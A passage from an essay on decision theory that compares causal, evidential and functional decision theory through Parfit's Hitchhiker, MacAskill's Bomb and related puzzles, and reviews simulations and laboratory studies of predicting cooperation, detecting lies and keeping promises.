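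An evidentialist can correctly reply that, among people who receive the letter, everyone who pays turns out to have a sound house, while everyone who refuses faces a bill for $1,000,000. But the same kind of comparison among people who have reached the city favours refusing to pay the driver. Anyone who defends paying the driver by counting the travellers left in the desert should also count the homeowners who never got a letter, and then refusing to pay on receiving the letter looks better. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the EDT agent pays even if she already knows that she will.

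CDT and FDT agree here, but for different reasons. A CDT agent with termites believes that if she had paid, the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there, and she would have lost another $1,000. But then the predictor, who never errs, would have been wrong. An FDT agent believes that the letter wouldn't have come. CDT gives the answer that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it does so by holding the prediction fixed when the act changes, which is also why a CDT agent in the hitchhiker's place wouldn't pay.

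### A father who reasoned alike

In Schwarz's Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He values existing very highly, even if he is miserable. The case involves neither a threat nor a predictor.

Under CDT and EDT the son remains childless, because he already exists and having a child won't change that. Under FDT he has to consider that if the theory recommended remaining childless, his father might well have followed that recommendation, and the son would never have been born. Suppose he values not existing at 0, a miserable life with a child at 80 and a happy life without one at 100, and let q be the probability that his father's choice depended on the same function as his own. Having a child has an expected value of 80, and remaining childless has an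 expected value of 100 × (1 − q), so FDT recommends having the child if q is above 20%.

Subjunctive dependence doesn't require a predictor, so it doesn't matter that the father never predicted anything about his son. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with an example of two calculators on opposite sides of the universe. If father and son were both working out what FDT recommends in the same situation, their answers depended on the same function.

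Heighn instead argues that the comparison is unfair. Because the father followed FDT, an FDT son can't choose a happy childless life without supposing his father childless too, while a CDT son can. Heighn says that in a mirror-image case, where the father followed CDT, an FDT son would live happily while a CDT son wouldn't exist. This can't be right, because a father who followed CDT would have remained childless whatever theory his son followed, so the FDT son wouldn't exist either.

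Heighn's other variant is better. In it, the man knows that his father followed the same decision theory as he does. If both follow FDT, the man exists but is miserable, and if both follow CDT, he is never born. Since he prefers a miserable life to none, FDT does better by his own values. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 post, makes a broader complaint of this kind. It argues that scenarios designed to make FDT look bad are open to symmetry arguments, and that critics wouldn't apply the same scrutiny to other ways of making decisions.

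But it is hard to see how an FDT family could get started. A commenter on Schwarz's post points out that each man has a child because his own existence depends on the same reasoning, but this can't be true of the first man. He has no reason to make himself miserable, so he remains childless, and none of the later generations exist. Schwarz replies to a similar objection that the son only has *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice. This makes the story possible, but it also gives the son reason to doubt that his father was answering quite the same question. With the values above, FDT would recommend a happy childless life if the son thought there was less than a 20% chance that his father's choice depended on the same reasoning as his own.

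### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill's Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is harder to explain away. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs her $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor, who errs only once in a trillion trillion times, simulated her to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right, and nothing in it if the prediction was Left. In a note, the predictor explains that the prediction was Right.

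CDT and EDT recommend taking Right and losing $100, while FDT recommends taking Left. If the agent's function output "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it, so there would be no bomb and the agent would save $100. The predictor rewards or punishes only the predicted choice, whatever theory leads to it, so the problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard.

MacAskill argues that an agent who is certain what each act will bring about should choose the act with the best outcome, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Several people replied that paying the driver also violates this principle. MacAskill can accept this because he favours a "global" version of CDT, which evaluates characters and rules as well as acts. On that view, the hitchhiker should be the sort of person who pays, but paying is still the wrong act. His principle therefore won't persuade anyone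 who already thinks the hitchhiker should pay, though the Bomb case might if they can't bring themselves to recommend Left.

Demski replies that we should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. By those probabilities, someone who would take Left is almost certain to save $100, and complaining about the bomb is like complaining that a bet was irrational because it lost. Another MIRI researcher compares MacAskill to someone who calls airline passengers morons because their plane crashed. But the passengers didn't know about the crash when they boarded, whereas the agent in Bomb knows about the bomb before she chooses. If the passengers had learned at the gate that the plane would crash, they would have been foolish to board.

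MacAskill also worries that this standard would require people to ignore what they have learned. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees that you should, but replies that the best policy, judged from before the tasting, is to eat whichever sandwich you turn out to like, so learning matters in the usual way. In Bomb, the best policy from the earlier standpoint is to take Left even on seeing a bomb. Demski thinks we could set that standpoint aside only by describing the problem without saying how anyone comes to face it. This makes his position coherent, but it doesn't give someone looking at a bomb a new reason to care about the earlier standpoint.

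Others have asked what the predictor's simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so a real agent who sees a bomb is seeing one of the predictor's rare mistakes. Nobody predicted what she would do on seeing a bomb, so UDT lets her take Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. A person who cares only about herself would still take Right, since she has nothing to lose if she is simulated and could lose her life if she is real. The commenter who made this point conceded that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone as "me". He thought the objection might therefore work for human beings.

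Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), removes the ambiguity by stipulating that there is no simulation and that the predictor considers exactly what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. The Right box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. He accepts that the agent should take Left if she has committed to acting as her earlier self would have wanted. His imagined agent cries, reaches for the glitter, and finally burns to death out of loyalty to her past self. Dai objected that treating this as commitment rather than rational choice gives up the word "rational" too soon, because there might be a single account on which we should always do what is rational.

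The size of the stakes may also distort people's judgement. One commenter imagines a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. He thinks most people wouldn't press it, though they take far greater risks to save far less, such as by crossing a road. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If she is wrong 1% of the time, people who would take Left lose $10 on average, and people who would take Right on seeing the fine lose $99. Taking Left when you can see the fine no longer seems horrifying but still seems like a mistake, so horror explains some of the reaction to Bomb but probably not all of it.

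The tiny error rate also makes the case hard to imagine accurately. As a reader of Heighn's post noted, the note is much more likely to be false than the predictor is to have erred. Suppose a woman is sure that she would take Left, and thought there was a one in a billion chance that someone would plant a convincing fake bomb. When she sees a bomb, a fake is a million billion times likelier than a mistake by the predictor, so she should take Left and save the $100 even according to CDT. MacAskill has to stipulate that she is certain the bomb is real, and readers may find it hard to imagine both that certainty and the predictor's accuracy at once.

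### Seeing the good outcome or the bad one

Parfit's Hitchhiker and Bomb differ in what the agent sees and what she has to give up. The hitchhiker sees that things have gone well and would lose only a little money by paying, while the agent in Bomb sees that things have gone badly and would die if she took Left. Someone who wants to defend both paying the driver and taking Right could appeal to these differences. To test whether they justify both choices, we need cases that vary them separately.

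One altered case comes from the comments on Schwarz's post. Alice gave Fred $20 on Monday, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she gave him $20 only because she had worked out that FDT would tell him to return the $9, and that she would otherwise have given him $10. FDT tells him to return it, since ending up with $11 is better than ending up with $10. Like the hitchhiker, Fred knows he has already benefited from the prediction, but he probably won't feel much inclination to give Alice the money.

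For the opposite combination, suppose a driver rescues only people who would send her $1,000 whether or not she rescued them. This is the hitchhiker version of Drescher's rule for the transparent boxes. She leaves behind a traveller who can still send the money by phone. Under FDT, the traveller sends it, because people who would do so are usually rescued. The payment is the same as in the original story, but sending it to someone who has just left you to die seems absurd.

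| Case | What the agent sees | CDT and EDT | FDT | What following FDT costs her now | Does FDT's choice fit the earlier decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's Hitchhiker | She is in the city | Refuse | Pay | $1,000 | Yes |
| Fred and Alice | He has $20 | Keep it | Return $9 | $9 | Yes |
| Procreation | He exists | No child | Child | His happiness | Yes |
| Payment from the desert | The driver has left | Send nothing | Send $1,000 | $1,000 | No |
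| Blackmail | She has received a threat | Pay $1 | Refuse | Ruin, less the $1 saved | No |
| Bomb | There is a bomb in Left | Right | Left | Her life, less the $100 saved | No |

The last column suggests a more principled distinction than whether the news is good or bad. Schmied describes Bomb as a transparent Newcomb problem in which the agent finds herself in an "impossible reality", rather than a possible one that she only has to make real. The hitchhiker who pays does what the driver predicted, and 990 of every thousand people who would pay end up in her situation. When the agent in Bomb takes Left, she proves the predictor wrong, and almost nobody who would take Left sees a bomb.

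One could therefore follow the best policy only when doing so is consistent with the prediction being accurate. An agent with this rule pays the driver, takes Right and gives the blackmailer his dollar. She also returns Alice's $9 and, if she is sure enough about her father, has the child, so the rule still leads to some awkward verdicts. It doesn't settle how she should respond to the termite letter, since an accurate predictor could have sent it whether she was going to pay or refuse.

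The more serious difficulty is how to justify the rule. Reliable blackmailers will threaten her and reliable predictors will put bombs in her Left box, so she will repeatedly lose small sums that an FDT agent almost always keeps. If paying the driver is rational because would-payers do better on average, then taking Left is rational for the same reason, so she needs another argument for paying. Gauthier's is the most promising because it doesn't extend to Bomb, where someone who takes Left and burns is far worse off than if she had been disposed to take Right. But it is still open to Parfit's objection that the hitchhiker already has the benefit.

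A follower of FDT can treat most realistic versions of these cases differently without the extra rule. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten thousand chance that the predictor would put a bomb in Left whatever she was going to do, and she values her life at $10,000,000. Before she sees the boxes, her expected loss is $1,000 if she is disposed to take Left and about $100 if she is disposed to take Right, so she takes Right. The hitchhiker's decision depends much less on such doubts, since she should pay even if there is only a one in five hundred chance that the driver is reading her decision. But MacAskill stipulates that there is no such doubt about the predictor, and an FDT agent who accepts this has to take Left.

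## Simulations and experiments

The thought experiments assume a driver who predicts well. Experiments can help settle whether people predict one another that well, and computer simulations can show which kinds of agent multiply when predictions are that accurate.

### Topper's simulated population

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper had followers of CDT and FDT compete for descendants. He used the transparent Newcomb problem, which he invited the reader to think of as Parfit's Hitchhiker because the two have the same structure.

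The main run starts with 3,000 agents, half of each kind. In each generation, every agent plays 100 rounds against a predictor who is right 99% of the time. One box always holds 1,000. The other holds 10,000 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the 1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The program then copies 1% of the agents, favouring those who earned most, and deletes 1%, favouring those who earned least. It also gives one agent in a thousand a new type at random, as a kind of mutation. On average, the agents earn

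- FDT: 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910
- CDT: 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100

FDT agents earn nine times as much, so they account for about nine in ten of the first copies. They spread so fast that even when Topper started with only CDT agents, the population reached the same mix of agents within 200 generations.

The speed at which would-payers take over means little, because it depends on the starting wealth chosen for the simulation. Copying agents in proportion to their earnings only works with positive numbers, and the hitchhiker's payoffs are all zero or negative, so a simulation of her case would have to add some starting wealth to every outcome. If everyone starts with $1,001,000, would-payers average ninety times as much as would-refusers, but if everyone starts with $100 million, would-payers average less than 1% more and take over far more slowly.

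Topper also drew the two prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, keeping the accuracy above 50%. FDT quickly took over in three of the first six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%. That share of runs is about what his formula implies. With accuracy p, an FDT agent leaves the smaller prize only if it is less than 2 − 1/p times the larger one, which should happen in about 61% of random draws. In the rest, she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, and neither has an advantage. So this simulation mostly confirms averages that one can work out by hand.

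Topper's other games are harder to work out by hand because an agent's payoff depends on who else is in the population. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. They get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. The population starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperate, and agents who always defect, as CDT recommends. Before choosing, each player receives a signal that identifies the other's type correctly 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate only when the signal identifies the other player as an FDT agent. In the first generation they average 6.8, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they eventually dominate. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, FDT agents never cooperate and spread no faster than defectors. They begin to win when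 the signal's accuracy reaches about 65%.

The simulation leaves out an agent who looks like an FDT agent but defects. Biologists call a visible badge of cooperation a "greenbeard" signal. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, describe the usual worry that deceptive defectors can copy such signals. With Topper's numbers, a single impostor in the first generation would average (4 + 10 + 9.4)/3 = 7.8, more than anyone else. In a population otherwise made up of FDT agents, an impostor would get 9.4 and the FDT agents 6.7. Impostors would therefore spread until FDT agents could no longer rely on the signal enough to cooperate.

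The transparent Newcomb simulation excludes impostors too, because the predictor reads every agent equally well and no mutation can change that. This matches Parfit's story, in which the stranded driver can't lie convincingly. But FDT's success depends on agents being this predictable, and Topper assumed that they are without showing that such predictability would evolve or last.

In the remaining game, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper had programmed his CDT agents to ignore one another when estimating the average, and he concedes that this makes their reasoning "perhaps rather shallow". He left EDT out of all three games because of its problems and unpopularity. In the transparent Newcomb problem, EDT agents would have done as badly as CDT agents.

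Topper hopes that an evolutionary test will dissolve some of the philosophical questions about rationality. A causal theorist need not change her view, because the program is in effect Greene's experiment, which varies the decision theory, and she already accepts the results of that experiment. Running the program for more generations would not help settle which act is rational once both boxes are visibly full.

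### Predicting what a stranger will do

Topper argues that people are partly transparent, because poker players would otherwise have no reason to study each other's faces. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had tested something closer to the driver's task in 1993. They told 99 people that they would play a prisoner's dilemma for money in groups of three, and first had each group talk for half an hour. The players could make promises, but nobody would enforce them. Each player then predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were better than chance.

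Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and combined the results with those of the original and two earlier replications, one by Jeannette Brosig and one by Lawrence Reed and colleagues. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio: the odds that a player predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that she predicts it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means that her predictions don't distinguish cooperators from defectors. If she has the same reliability r for both, the ratio equals (r/(1 − r))², so it can be converted into r, the measure used for the driver.

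| Experiment | People | Predictions | Odds ratio | Equivalent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 2.58 | 62% |
| Sparks and colleagues, groups of three or four | 60 | 168 | 0.90 | 49% |
| Sparks and colleagues, groups of three | 84 | 167 | 2.19 | 60% |
| Sparks and colleagues, pairs and threes, choices revealed afterwards | 158 | 283 | 4.00 | 67% |
| All six experiments combined | 702 | 1,368 | 2.19 | 60% |

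The 95% confidence interval for the combined estimate corresponds to a reliability of 54% to 65%. This is far below the 99% of the standard story and below Topper's 70%, but well above the 50.03% at which being a would-payer starts to be worthwhile. With a driver who is 60% reliable and acts on her predictions, would-payers have an expected payoff of −400,600 and would-refusers −600,000.

Whether a selfish driver would act on such predictions depends on the cost of the detour and on how many travellers would pay. If only a tenth would, a traveller predicted to pay with 60% reliability is worth about $143 to her on average, which doesn't cover a $200 detour. Participants in these experiments cooperated more often than that. In the experiment by Manson and colleagues, 66% of choices were cooperative, so a driver who met similar travellers could profitably pick up all of them without looking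 at their faces.

The 60% figure may slightly understate what people can tell from a conversation. Sparks and colleagues left out players who announced that they would defect, since their partners always believed them. On the other hand, results vary between experiments more than chance would explain, and some players already knew each other.

Manson and colleagues got a different result when they didn't announce the game in advance. They had 105 students talk for ten minutes in groups of three, and only then told them they would play a prisoner's dilemma. The players predicted their partners' choices correctly 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given 108. Folded arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face didn't predict who would defect either, although an earlier study had linked these gestures to selfish play.

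This fits Arbital's explanation that the driver can tell from the hitchhiker's face what the hitchhiker expects to do, since the students had no such expectation to reveal while they were chatting. But the students may also have failed because they assumed that others were like them and paid little attention to what they had seen. They made their own choices before predicting anyone else's, and 87% of their predictions matched the choice they had just made.

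### The face and the promise

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports an experiment that separated what people learn by looking at someone from what they learn by talking. Pairs of strangers in Amsterdam played a single prisoner's dilemma under one of four conditions. The accuracy column in the table is the average probability, in percent, that players assigned to cooperation when their partner cooperated, minus the average when their partner defected. Perfect prediction would score 100 and guessing 0.

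| Contact before choosing | Share who cooperated | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None (they met afterwards) | 21% | 6 |
| Ten seconds together in silence | 24% | 2 |
| Two minutes' talk, no promises allowed | 43% | 16 |
| Two minutes' talk, promises allowed | 77% | 37 |

Players' scores were statistically indistinguishable from guessing both when they had no contact with a stranger and when they saw the stranger's face in silence for ten seconds. Scores were higher when they talked, and promises helped most.

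One reason is that, when promises were allowed, 17 of the 74 players defected and ten of those 17 had made no promise. A driver could have spotted most of these defectors by noticing who didn't promise to pay. This makes her task easier than in Parfit's story, where the motorist does promise and the driver has to decide whether to believe him.

Research on lie detection is closer to that situation. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges with no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies.

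Suppose the driver believes true and false promises at these rates and rescues everyone she believes. People who would pay can then expect −$390,610, and people who would refuse can expect −$470,000. Even though the driver is a poor judge, being willing to pay is worth $79,390, because the fee is tiny compared with the value of a life. The advantage would disappear if the fee rose above about 13% of the value of rescue. Most everyday favours are worth much less than a life, so a person who will repay them often gains little from a stranger's ability to read her, and needs a reputation as well.

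There is also little sign of people unusually good at detecting lies, like the Paul Ekman of Yudkowsky's story. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best individual score in these studies was about 75%, no higher than the top score would have been if that many people had all guessed. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

The 54% figure also depends on the mix of true and false statements. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the same data, taking into account that these experiments typically use equal numbers of truths and lies. Judges who tend to believe people will do better where most people are honest. At the rates above, they would be right about 60% of the time if nine in ten promises were sincere, but only 48% if nine in ten were false. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a real driver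 would do on a particular road.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

The driver also needs some hitchhikers who would pay, and experiments suggest that many people would. In the condition where He and colleagues allowed promises, 43 of the 49 players who clearly promised to cooperate did so, compared with only three of the 13 who made no promise.

In a prisoner's dilemma, however, neither player knows what the other has done. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used a game whose payoffs are closer to the hitchhiker's. Player A can opt out, which gives both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and give A a five-in-six chance of $12. In some sessions, B could send A a written message first. B's best outcome is to be trusted and keep the money, which corresponds to free rescue, followed by being trusted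 and sharing (paid rescue), and then by A opting out (abandonment).

The match isn't perfect, because B chose without knowing whether A had trusted her. She was like the bandaged hitchhiker, who must say yes or no before finding out where she is. An evidential theorist could therefore advise B to share if B thought A was good at predicting her, though A had only a written message to base a prediction on.

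People shared more often when they could send messages. Charness and Dufwenberg suggest this is because a promise raises the other person's expectations, and people feel guilty about letting that person down. Another explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. He had 192 students exchange short messages in pairs, then chose one member of each pair at random to decide how to divide the money, with the same options that B had. Most of these deciders had promised to share. Before they decided, he gave half of them a new partner, who had often received a promise from somebody else. He told the deciders about the switch but not their new partners, so the partners' expectations were about the same either way. Deciders who had promised to share did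 so 73% of the time with their original partner, but only 54% of the time with a new partner who had received someone else's promise, so they seem to have cared about keeping their own word.

This is useful for studying Parfit's Hitchhiker because nobody in Vanberg's game acted on a prediction of what the decider would do. The partner had no choice to make, and the roles were assigned at random. An FDT agent who cared only about money might still share if she thought everyone in the room reasoned as she did, since a policy of sharing earns 10 on average across the two roles and one of keeping earns 7. But that reason applies equally to old and new partners, so it can't explain the gap between 73% and 54%. Promise-keeping in the laboratory is therefore not good evidence that people reason as FDT recommends.

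In an experiment by Ismayilov and Potters, people tended to keep written promises even when they knew the message had never reached the other player. They interpreted this as evidence that trustworthy people are more likely to make promises, rather than that promises make people trustworthy. *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) reports that teams of two promised to cooperate as often as individuals did, but consistently broke their promises. Teams whose members couldn't talk to each other kept their promises more often than individuals did, so discussing the choice with a teammate seems to weaken whatever makes people keep their word.

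### Honour, gratitude and natural selection

A natural explanation of why real hitchhikers would pay is that they value honour, or feel grateful to someone who has saved their lives. Manson and colleagues describe the Frank–Hirshleifer model, on which natural selection produced such feelings because other people could see them. Emotions such as sympathy and gratitude make people generous even when generosity doesn't benefit them, but also produce expressions that are hard to fake, so others can choose to deal with people who have these emotions. On this view, our ancestors repeatedly met people like Parfit's driver, who were less likely to help those who would have cheated them.

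The theory has the same weakness as Topper's simulation, because a mutation that let someone look grateful without feeling it would spread. Manson and colleagues think that a continuing arms race between deceivers and sceptical observers could still leave a lot of cooperation and a little exploitation, which would fit observers who do somewhat better than chance.

Other explanations don't require a driver who can read faces. Groups whose culture encouraged cooperation may have outcompeted others. Or our ancestors may have been likely to meet the same people again, so keeping a promise usually brought later benefits. Sparks and colleagues suspect that a few minutes' conversation between students at the same university can make them act as if their choices could affect their reputations, even when the experimenters guarantee secrecy. If so, some of the cooperation in these experiments comes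 from concern for reputation, which Parfit's Hitchhiker has to exclude.

Whichever explanation is right, honour and gratitude change the hitchhiker's payoffs. The guilt model of Charness and Dufwenberg shows how. Suppose the hitchhiker thinks that the driver gave a probability t to being paid, and that each dollar by which she disappoints the driver feels as bad as losing g dollars. Then

- paying is worth −1,000
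- refusing is worth −1,000 × g × t

The hitchhiker does better by paying whenever g × t is more than 1. If t is 0.99 and g is 1.5, refusing is worth −1,485. Paying is then the right choice under CDT, EDT and FDT, so her survival is not evidence for any of them.

The original question returns if her sense of honour is too weak to make paying the better option for her. Suppose that breaking her word would feel as bad as losing $1,500, however large the fee, and that the driver asks for $2,000. Once she is in the city, refusing leaves her $500 better off, even counting her bad conscience. Under both CDT and EDT, she should refuse, and a driver who foresees this leaves her in the desert. The question is then whether she should pay even though paying is worse for her by her own standards, all things considered, and explaining where those standards came from doesn't answer it.

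The evolutionary explanation gives another reason to discount readers' feeling that the hitchhiker should pay. If selection or upbringing produced that feeling, readers would have it whether or not a purely selfish person has any reason to pay.

Selection can't identify the correct decision theory either, because it depends on what agents do and not on their reasons. Suppose Topper's population also included some CDT agents who hate taking the small prize on top of the large one as much as losing 2,000, but who don't mind taking it when the other box is empty. When both boxes are full, these agents leave the small prize behind. The predictor usually foresees this, so they earn 9,910 on average and would have as many descendants as the FDT agents.
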